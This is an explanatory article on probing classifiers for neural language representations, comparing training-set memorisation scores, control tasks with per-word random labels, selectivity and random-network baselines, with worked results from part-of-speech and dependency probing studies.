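# Measuring probe complexity by memorisation or by held-out accuracy: what training-set accuracy reveals about a representation

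## What a probe's accuracy can be credited to

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what those vectors encode. High accuracy at predicting a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, suggests that the network has encoded that property, but part of the accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned during training. To find out how much, researchers train the same kind of classifier on random labels and measure its accuracy. Some measure it on the training examples, others on held-out examples. These two scores measure different things, and either is easy to confuse with the probe's accuracy on its training examples with their true labels, which most training runs also report.

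### Representations, probes and tags

The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence its grammatical category. "Run" is a verb in "they run every morning" and a noun in "a long run". These two occurrences are separate tokens of the same word type. A modern language model computes a vector for each token at each layer, called the token's representation at that layer. The two tokens of "run" get different vectors because the model also uses the surrounding words to compute them.

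Researchers run a tagged text through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and store each token's representation with its correct tag. They train the probe on most of these pairs and hold out the rest. The probe's accuracy usually means the share of held-out tokens it tags correctly.

A linear probe computes a score for each tag, which is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates plus a constant, and picks the tag with the highest score. Its output is softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the representation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) first passes *h* through one or more hidden layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. For vectors of 1,000 coordinates and the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of tagged newspaper text, a linear probe has about 45,000 adjustable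 numbers. A multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 1.05 million.

Researchers have trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word type one vector regardless of context, since at least 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Part-of-speech tagging has remained in use as a probing task since then. For example, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues probed Llama-3-8B for parts of speech in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026).

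### Where the credit can go

Suppose a probe scores 87.8. Belinkov asks whether that is high or low, and the number alone gives no answer, since it depends on the probe and on the probe's training data as well as on the network. Researchers have read good scores as signs that a representation is of high quality, or that the information in it is "readable" or "extractable", often without defining the terms. (Whether the network *uses* the information is a separate question, which probe accuracy leaves open in any case.)

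Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask: does the representation encode linguistic structure, or "has the probe just learned the task?" If a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task learnable from the sentence itself. The companion post, Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training an image classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to classify images. The concern persists with newer models. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, also starts from the premise that accuracy alone can't separate what the representation encodes from what the probe can learn.

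A probe can tag most words correctly by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) built a tagger that only looks up each word in a dictionary compiled from the training labels. It correctly tagged 86% of English tokens, 87% of Finnish and 72% of Marathi. A probe that could identify the word, and nothing more, could do about as well.

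Probes can often recover a word's identity from its representation. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state in several current models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovered later. A probe can therefore use word identity as a shortcut, though more easily at some layers than others. The shortcut also applies beyond tagging. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe can decode facts about a word's letters largely from the token embedding, the vector that the model looks up before processing any context. Baselines given only the word helped rule out claims that a simpler analysis would have supported.

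A toy example from Stanford NLP shows how a probe's accuracy can mislead. In it, a language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network has only two kinds of representation, M and N, which do not distinguish R from S. A probe given only M or N cannot distinguish them either. But if the representation also encodes the identity of the word, as it does in real networks, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises, which hides the network's failure to distinguish the two. Credit for the higher accuracy is shared, because the representation supplies the word's identity and the probe supplies its tag. Together they act as a lookup table, which can be mistaken for knowledge of grammar.

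### The untrained encoder

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested which training task teaches a network most about syntax. They compared encoders (the part of a network that turns a sentence into vectors) trained on language modelling, translation and two other tasks. All were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update a running state. The baseline was an untrained LSTM with random weights. They trained a probe on each encoder's output to predict Penn Treebank tags, using all of the tagged training sentences, then a tenth, then a hundredth. Each probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

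| Share of tagged sentences used to train the probe | Best trained encoder | Untrained encoder, first layer | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the probe's accuracy on an untrained network was within about three points of its accuracy on the best network. It was also higher than that of the simple rule in the last column, so the probe was extracting more from the untrained network than the identity of the current word. With 1% of the data, accuracy on the untrained network dropped 19 points and fell below that rule, while accuracy on the trained encoder dropped two points.

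To explain this, Zhang and Bowman proposed that random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so the hidden state at each word retains some information about that word and its neighbours. A probe trained on enough tagged sentences could then memorise configurations of words together with their tags, while a probe trained on few sentences would have too little to memorise from. To test this idea, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, choosing among roughly 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained one.

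That is good evidence that the trained encoders' lead in tagging comes from something other than better access to word identities. It is weaker evidence about any single score. Trained vectors also contain word identities, though in a less accessible form, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 97.0% comes from the encoder and how much from the probe's memorisation. Cutting the data also has more than one effect. The most-frequent-tag rule itself lost eight points, presumably in large part because many held-out words no longer appeared in the training sentences, and a trained encoder can help with unfamiliar words while a memorised list can't.

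The finding has held up on newer networks, with a qualification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran linear tagging probes on every layer of BERT, a widely studied language model, and on 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights. Probes on the real BERT were statistically significantly more accurate than probes on the random copies only in the middle layers, and by much smaller margins than over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

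### Random labels and three numbers

An untrained network is a control on the representation because it changes the vectors while the labels stay true. A control on the probe keeps the vectors and makes the labels meaningless. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses both. It probes a model's states before the first training step to show what training added, and it fits probes to random labels to show what a probe can predict when the targets have nothing to do with the task.

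Suppose someone labels every word in the vocabulary with a random part of speech, so that "run" becomes a determiner and "the" an adverb. No network can have learned these labels in training, because they have no connection with language or with anything else in its training data. If a probe can reproduce them, the probe itself must have learned them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which reads a reasoning model's final answer out of its hidden states, trained a probe on random labels for this reason, to make sure that its probe "is not learning the task on its own".

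To fit random labels, a probe has to tell one word from another, and some representations make that easier than others. A random-label score therefore depends on the vectors and the training procedure as well as the probe. It estimates the probe's capacity in that setting, meaning how many arbitrary labellings of the data this family of probes can fit.

Researchers have turned the idea into two measurements. Let the training tokens have representations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and true tags $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and let $\hat g_{\ell}$ be the probe trained on a set of labels $\ell$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

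The memorisation score comes from shuffling the tags over the individual training tokens. One "run" may receive a noun's tag and the next a comma's, and nothing about a token predicts its label any longer. With $\tilde y$ for the shuffled tags,

$$\text{memorisation score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat g_{\tilde y}(h_i)=\tilde y_i\right].$$

A probe trained on shuffled labels and tested on the same tokens can score above chance only by memorising their labels. Pimentel and colleagues use this accuracy to measure a probe's complexity and call the measure label-shuffled complexity.

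Held-out accuracy on random labels needs a different kind of randomness. Here each word type $v$ gets one random label $C(v)$, which all its tokens share in training and held-out data alike. If the $m$ held-out tokens are the words $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ with representations $h'_1,\dots,h'_m$, then

$$\text{held-out accuracy on random labels} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat g_{C}(h'_j)=C(x'_j)\right].$$

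Although the tokens are new, most of the words also appear in the training set, so a probe that has learned to recognise words and memorised their labels will do well. Hewitt and Liang call this kind of task a control task, and define selectivity as the ordinary probing accuracy minus the accuracy on the control task.

Real-label training accuracy involves no randomness at all:

$$\text{real-label training accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat g_{y}(h_i)=y_i\right].$$

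Training-set accuracy on the true labels is calculated in the same way as the memorisation score and on the same tokens, but with different labels. True tags follow rules, so a probe can score highly by learning the rules, memorising individual cases, or doing some of each. An accuracy of 99% on the true labels therefore does not show how much the probe has memorised.

### What to randomise and which data to score

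Anyone who runs a random-label test must decide how to randomise the labels and which data to score the probe on. Pimentel and colleagues name both choices when they distinguish their method from Hewitt and Liang's. They shuffle labels over tokens and score the probe on its training set, whereas Hewitt and Liang randomised labels over types and scored the probe on held-out data.

The choice of what to randomise depends on the suspected shortcut. In tagging, a probe might rely on word identity, so Bondielli and colleagues gave every word type a random tag. A probe that relied on word identity alone would fit those labels as well as the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching a given state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with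 early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by working out where in the chain a state comes from. The control labels are therefore based on position. One version gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any finer relation between states and labels.

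Sometimes the data split alone prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising words, without a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, has no word types in common between its training and test data. Memorising the training words therefore doesn't help on the test set. A control task that assigns each word a random label is also useless with this split, because a probe can't learn the random labels of words absent from its training data.

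Which data to score follows partly from the choice of labels, because not every combination measures something.

| Labels the probe trains on | Scored on the training examples | Scored on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Real-label training accuracy | Ordinary probing accuracy |
| One random label per word type | Fit to an arbitrary word-to-label list | Control-task accuracy, the basis of selectivity |
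| Labels shuffled over single examples | Memorisation score | Chance level, whatever the probe's capacity |

In the last cell, labels are assigned to individual examples at random, so the training labels carry no information about the held-out ones, and more capacity doesn't help. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a common check with the same property, training the probe on permuted labels and testing it on examples with their true labels. This is a sound way to find out whether a good held-out result depends on the link between vectors and labels, or whether the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure could have produced it alone. But it doesn't measure capacity, because a probe that can store every training label and a probe that can store none should both score near chance.

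## Measuring capacity on held-out data: control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task, which gives each word type one random label.

### Building the control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has five steps:

1. Count how often each tag occurs among the tokens of the real data.
2. For every word type in the corpus, including those that occur only in the held-out data, draw one tag at random with those frequencies. If 13% of tokens are singular nouns, each type has a 13% chance of becoming one.
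3. Replace every token's real tag with the tag drawn for its type, in the training, development and test data alike.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the same representations and the new labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out tokens and subtract that from the original probe's held-out accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

According to Hewitt and Liang, the exact distribution in step 2 isn't crucial. They used the real tag frequencies so that each label would be about as common in the control task as in the real one. The frequencies match only on average, because a few words such as "the" account for a large share of any English text, and whichever tags those words are assigned become common. Averaging the results over several draws of the control is therefore worthwhile.

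A mistake in step 3 can ruin the measurement without raising an error. If the code draws fresh labels for the held-out data, the probe can only guess at them, control accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity comes out far too high. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) avoided this by drawing one mapping from words to tags and using it to relabel the training, validation and test sets of their corpus.

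"The same settings" in step 4 includes any the researcher has tuned. For example, each control probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used the regularisation strength already chosen for the matching real probe.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control for a task about sentence structure. In a dependency tree, each word attaches to another word, its head. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked". The real task is to pick each word's head from the words of the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "dog" is assigned the last rule, every "dog" in the corpus has the final word of its sentence as its head. These rules work for sentences of any length, whereas a random position might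 not exist in a given sentence, since a ten-word sentence has no seventeenth word. The resulting edges may not form a tree, but this doesn't matter because the scoring treats each word separately.

Some tasks have no obvious control of this kind. Aduah and Meyer also probed for the topic of a news article, where one label covers the whole text and a label per word makes no sense. They probed for named entities too, but a name can span several words, and it isn't clear how to assign random labels to such spans. For both tasks, they compared the results with those from untrained networks instead.

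### Why held-out accuracy can measure memorisation

Memorisation normally shows up as a gap between training and held-out accuracy, because details of particular training examples don't help on new ones. In a control task, the labels a probe memorises also help on held-out data, because most held-out tokens are words that had the same labels in training.

The probe still has to learn to map something that a word's vectors share to the label. Storing the training vectors isn't enough, because the word's vector in a new sentence differs from all of them.

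Words that never occurred in training limit the score. Their labels are random, so no probe can do better than guess, and the best guess is the commonest label. Hewitt and Liang give the ceiling in words: the share of evaluation tokens whose types occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If *u* is the share of unseen tokens and *c* the accuracy of guessing on them,

$$\text{ceiling} = (1-u) + uc = 1 - u(1-c).$$

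If 5% of held-out tokens are unseen and guessing the most common tag is wrong for 87% of those, a perfect lookup table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.87 = 95.65%.

The share of unseen tokens in newspaper text is somewhat lower. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning counted 4,467 unknown tokens among the 131,768 in a Penn Treebank development set (3.4%) and 3,649 among the 129,654 in the test set (2.8%). With the same 87% error rate on unseen words, the accuracy ceilings would be about 97.1% and 97.6%.

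Researchers who run a control task should calculate this ceiling for their own data split, because a control accuracy of 93% means nearly complete memorisation if the ceiling is 95.65%. A score clearly above the ceiling suggests that the held-out labels have leaked into training, or that the labels aren't random.

For the dependency control, a guess among three rules is right about a third of the time, so if 5% of tokens were unseen, the ceiling would fall only to about 96.7%.

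### Why each word type gets one label

Hewitt and Liang contrast their labels with those of earlier experiments that tested whether neural networks could fit pure noise. Unstructured labels help measure how expressive a network is in general. A control task is meant to measure how expressive a probe is with respect to one linguistic task, so its labels need structure that the probe could also exploit in the real task.

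The case for word identity is that researchers ordinarily score probes on held-out data, so a shortcut can inflate accuracy only if it still works on new text. Memorising that "dog" is usually a noun helps a probe with the next article, unlike memorising that one particular token in the training data was a noun.

Selectivity works the same way for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses it to test whether probes rely on a state's position in the written reasoning. The paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks and the control probes, trained on one random label per position, averaged 0.615, for a selectivity of 0.221. So the probes could detect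 roughly where a state came from, but this explains a minor part of their success. The real probe did slightly worse than its control in one case out of 50, scoring 0.524 on a causal judgement task with Qwen 2.5 7B.

When the researchers in the same study trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, they dropped the control with one random label per position, because the labels drawn for the two tasks were unrelated. A control of this kind needs labels that carry over from the training data to the evaluation data.

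### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers of bidirectional LSTMs. They trained probes on its first-layer representations of the 39,832 training sentences in the Penn Treebank and reported accuracy on the development set. ELMo is now outdated, but these results are still the usual reference for what selectivity can reveal.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
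|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The default multilayer probe is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but more than 21 points more accurate on the control task. It learned arbitrary labels for most of the vocabulary well enough to apply them in new sentences, and came within a few points of the ceiling that Manning's counts suggest. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its small advantage on the real tags may be due to its greater expressivity. The linear probe can also learn arbitrary labels, since its 71.2% accuracy on the control task is far above chance.

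For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores a possible head by multiplying the vectors of the two words with a learned matrix between them. At default settings it reached 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task but 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity can be negative because the two tasks differ in difficulty. In the control task, a random rule makes each word's head the word itself, the first word or the last word, so the probe needs to recognise the word and find that position. Finding the real head requires some information about the sentence's structure.

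The dependency results are best quoted from the paper's table. In the running text, Hewitt and Liang give a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but the table lists 16.7 for that probe with dropout and 6.6 for the default. The text also gives 1.3 for the probe with two hidden layers, which is again the dropout result; the default is 1.9. A later experiment in the paper, also with default settings, gives 6.7 for the bilinear probe on the same layer, so 6.6 is almost certainly right.

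### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang then restrained their probes in several ways, looking for settings that lowered control accuracy and left real accuracy nearly intact.

Narrowing the probe worked well. For a multilayer probe this means fewer hidden units. For a linear probe it means limiting the rank of the weight matrix, so that the representation has to pass through, say, ten numbers on its way to the 45 tag scores. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, the multilayer probe lost a tenth of a point on the real tags and 12 points on the control. (The table's caption puts the width at ten for all the narrowed tagging probes, though one sentence in the text gives 45 for the multilayer ones.)

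The two narrow probes in the table above both reduce the representation to ten numbers and have almost the same number of weights. The multilayer probe also sets any negative values among the ten to zero, and its control accuracy is 80.6, compared with 64.0 for the linear probe. The multilayer probe also has higher control accuracy than the full-rank linear probe, which has about four times as many weights. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much a probe can memorise.

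Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also produced accurate and selective probes, especially for dependency edges. There, a constant of 0.1 raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on the real task by about two points. The right constant was hard to predict.

Training on less data improved selectivity in tagging, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that the real task needs fewer examples than the control. But part of the improvement must occur whatever the probe's capacity, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types. More held-out tokens then have types absent from the training set, which lowers the maximum control accuracy. For dependency edges, training on less data reduced accuracy on the real task too much.

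Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it raised the selectivity of the linear tagging probe from 26.0 to 29.8 and that of the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7. It lowered the selectivity of the tagging probes with hidden layers, from 4.5 to 4.1 with one layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Stopping training early made little difference in tagging and helped somewhat with dependency edges.

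These mixed results are less surprising because researchers usually add regularisation such as dropout to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy, and a probe that has learned the control task well already has a small gap. A regularisation method can therefore work as intended without reducing this kind of memorisation.

The most selective probes overall were linear or bilinear, and they needed no search for the right settings. On dependency edges, however, multilayer probes were the most accurate of those tuned for selectivity, at 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and accept that a researcher may want a multilayer probe to find it.

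Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten multilayer probes. The multilayer probes were better at telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun. But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the treebank tags it as singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that a multilayer probe detects a plural marker and a proper name separately, then combines them into a tag itself. They base this on reading confusion matrices.

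### Comparing layers

Researchers often use probes to find which layer of a network best represents a property. Several researchers had found that ELMo's first layer gave higher tagging accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the layers again, this time measuring selectivity as well, and added an untrained LSTM that ran on ELMo's initial word vectors. The control accuracies below are calculated from their figures by subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy.

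| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes score 0.6 points higher on accuracy with the first layer, and 5.4 points higher on selectivity with the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's extra accuracy may come from its being closer to the input, which makes words easier for a probe to recognise, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech. The control result is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because it measures how well a probe *can* use word identity, not how much the probe relied on it to predict the real tags. The companion post by Stanford NLP says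 the result "merely reopens the question".

A multilayer probe predicts parts of speech about equally well from the second layer (97.0) and from the untrained LSTM (97.1). Word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must be relying on something that emerged in training to reach the same accuracy. The similar scores are therefore not evidence that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech.

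The pattern recurs in much larger models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe at the bottom of the network had an accuracy of 91.5% and a selectivity of 5.9 points. Halfway up, accuracy was 96.6% and selectivity was 53.8 points. Accuracy on inflection rose by only about five points, while accuracy on the random labels fell from 85.6% to 42.8%. Nearly all of the gain in selectivity therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read, rather than from inflection becoming easier to read. This is why it is better to report both accuracies than just their difference.

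Aduah and Meyer found a similar rise when they tagged six African languages with a probe of 50 hidden units. Selectivity was low in the early layers, climbed through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end. It was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, whose language family has little text in the training data of the seven models they tested.

Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict each word's lexeme, the dictionary entry that "walk" and "walked" share. Chinese words hardly change their form, so in Chinese this task, like the control task, is close to memorising one label per word type. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached up to 98.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was within about a tenth of a point of zero because it did about as well on the random labels.

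Li and Subramani's results mostly agree with the ELMo results. Linear probes were usually more selective than multilayer probes with one hidden layer, even where the multilayer probes were more accurate. But the multilayer probe was more selective for several models in Turkish and for Qwen2.5-1.5B on English inflection, where its selectivity a quarter of the way up the network was 58.8 points, compared with 48.3 for the linear probe. A linear probe is a sensible default when selectivity matters, but researchers still have to measure its selectivity.

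## When held-out controls give the wrong reading

A held-out score on random labels can look plausible and still mislead. Some of these scores can't vary with the probe's capacity at all. Others depend on the network as much as on the probe, or come from a control whose shortcut differs from the one in the real task.

### Shuffled labels on held-out data

A common mistake is to shuffle the labels over single examples, train a probe on them, and take its poor held-out accuracy as evidence that the probe can't memorise. Every probe does poorly on this test. Suppose there are *K* classes. Let $p_k$ be the share of held-out examples whose shuffled label is *k*, and $q_k$ the share for which the probe predicts *k*. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the examples, so prediction and label are independent, and both are *k* with probability $q_k p_k$. Adding up over the classes gives

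$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,p_k .$$

If the classes are equally common, every $p_k$ is 1/*K*. The $q_k$ add up to one, so the expected accuracy is 1/*K* whether the probe has memorised every training label or none.

When the classes are unequal, held-out control accuracy depends on how often the probe predicts each one. Suppose 80% of examples have one label and 20% have the other. A probe that can only learn to predict the common label scores 80%. A probe that has memorised its training set, and so predicts the labels in the same proportions, scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The probe with more capacity scores lower, and neither score measures memorisation.

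Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) report a control of this kind in *Knowing Before Answering*. They gave language models a question with five retrieved documents and trained a linear probe to predict whether the documents answer the question, lack the answer or contradict each other. The three classes are equally common. For the 13 models in the control, accuracy on the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, and accuracy after shuffling the labels averaged 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Guessing on their 1,435 test examples would give a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of about 0.012. The smallest model, with 90 million parameters, and the largest, with 32 billion, both scored 0.328 after shuffling, although the larger model's much longer vectors give its probe many more weights.

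Huq and colleagues conclude that their probe depends on meaningful labels "rather than the classifier simply separating arbitrary classes". The control supports the claim about meaningful labels, since class balance and the fitting procedure alone don't produce 0.9. It can't rule out a classifier that separates arbitrary classes, because a probe that had fitted all of its roughly 5,000 shuffled training labels would also score about 0.33 on the test set. Another of their baselines, a classifier given only weighted word counts of the question and documents, reached 0.356 on the real labels, which is more informative about what the language models contribute.

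### What shuffled labels can detect

A held-out score above chance on shuffled labels means something has gone wrong. Suppose a bug copies a share *d* of the held-out rows, with their shuffled labels, into the training set. If the probe memorises them, its expected held-out accuracy with *K* balanced classes is *d* + (1 − *d*)/*K*. With three classes and a tenth of the rows leaked, that is 40% instead of 33%. If the probe is too weak to memorise the leaked rows, its score will stay near chance and won't reveal the leak.

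Duplicates are harder to catch. If a text appears in both the training and test splits, shuffling labels row by row gives the copies unrelated labels, so accuracy stays at chance even though the duplicate inflates accuracy on the real labels. The control detects duplicates only if all copies of a text get the same random label. Translations raise the same problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses a benchmark with every scenario in Chinese and English, and trains separate probes for each language so that no scenario appears in training in one language and in testing in the other. If the languages had been mixed, row-by-row shuffling would not have exposed the overlap.

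Rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, also directly measures how much picking the best of many results raises the score. If 32 layers each scored at chance on average, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best layer would score about 2.5 points above chance. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real gain is probably smaller.

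A shuffled-label control should be averaged over many shuffles, particularly when the probe trains on shuffled labels but is tested on the true ones. If two classes are equally common and each class's vectors form a tight cluster, a simple probe trained on shuffled labels may assign one whole cluster to each class. Its accuracy on the true labels will then be close to either 0% or 100%, and only the average over many shuffles is 50%.

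Some uses of shuffled labels need no accuracy score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shifts a model's hidden state along the direction a probe has learned for a concept such as intention, and checks whether the model assigns more blame. One comparison applies a shift of the same size, at the same layer, along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. If both directions changed the model's judgment equally, the effect would have little to do with the concept.

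### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids guaranteed chance accuracy because each word type keeps its random label in the held-out data. But crediting the whole control score to the probe, on the grounds that no network can have learned random labels, can be badly wrong. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report such a case in *Probing via Prompting*.

The researchers probed GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, in three ways. The first probe was a logistic regression on the last layer, and the second was a multilayer network on a learned mixture of layers. The third method used GPT-2 itself as the classifier. The researchers gave it the sentence, followed by the word to be tagged, and took the tag that it scored highest as the next token. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 virtual tokens, which are vectors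 that GPT-2 processes as if they came before the text.

They then ran all three methods on the real tags and on a control task, first with the trained GPT-2 and then with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values.

| Method | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random GPT-2: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
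| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity but best by the random-network baseline, where a low score suggests that the method learns little by itself. Its baseline score on the real tags is 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. Logistic regression ranks ahead of the multilayer probe on both measures.

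When the network was random, control accuracy fell by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the multilayer probe and 13 for logistic regression. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed about the same. But in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe did better on the control task with an untrained LSTM than with ELMo's first layer. One possible reason is that their untrained LSTM still received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2.

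Li and colleagues favour the random-network result and regard prompting as the more selective method. Their data also allow a less favourable reading. With the random network, prompting fails at everything, including random labels, where it scores 7.66%, compared with 6.58% for always guessing the most common label. So its failure on real tags doesn't show that a prefix can't learn a task. With the trained network, the prefix learned random labels for much of the vocabulary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix has trainable parameters and could learn the target task too. They suggest that a prefix acts inside the network, so it can redirect useful computations in a trained network but has only noise to work with in a random one.

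A random network is therefore a poor test of a method that relies on the network's own computation. Selectivity can be criticised for the opposite reason, since part of prompting's 74.48% comes from GPT-2's ability to recognise words and follow the prefix. Li and colleagues ran all four combinations, which at least shows that the two controls conflict. With only one control, a researcher would have seen a clear ranking and had no reason to doubt it.

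The random-network scores also need the right baseline. On coreference, where the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing, all three methods scored exactly 78.33% with the random network. That is 28 points above a coin toss, but always giving the more common answer would score the same, so the result is no evidence that any method had learned the task.

### Should a probe lose marks for memorising?

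Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control labels. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In a control task it has the same label everywhere, so the task has no ambiguity and is not much like language. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. Choosing probes for high selectivity then favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask, "But why should we punish memorization?", because knowing a language includes knowing many individual words.

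Behind this is a different idea of what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues define it as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which a representation *R* reduces uncertainty about a tag *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the latter directly, but a probe's average log loss on new data, $H_q(T\mid R)$, is an upper bound:

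$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \text{the probe's estimation error}.$$

The error is never negative, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call the question a false dichotomy.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, provided every token in every sentence gets its own distinct vector. This condition is almost certain to hold with real-valued vectors, and it means one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also covers an untrained network with distinct vectors. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from a random one,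 or one layer from another. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers find a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

Hewitt and Liang's aim was closer to that second question. They wanted to compare a probe's accuracy with its "capacity to memorize from word types". A lookup table solves the control task perfectly, but this isn't a flaw for their purpose, because the control is meant to show how close a probe comes to being a lookup table.

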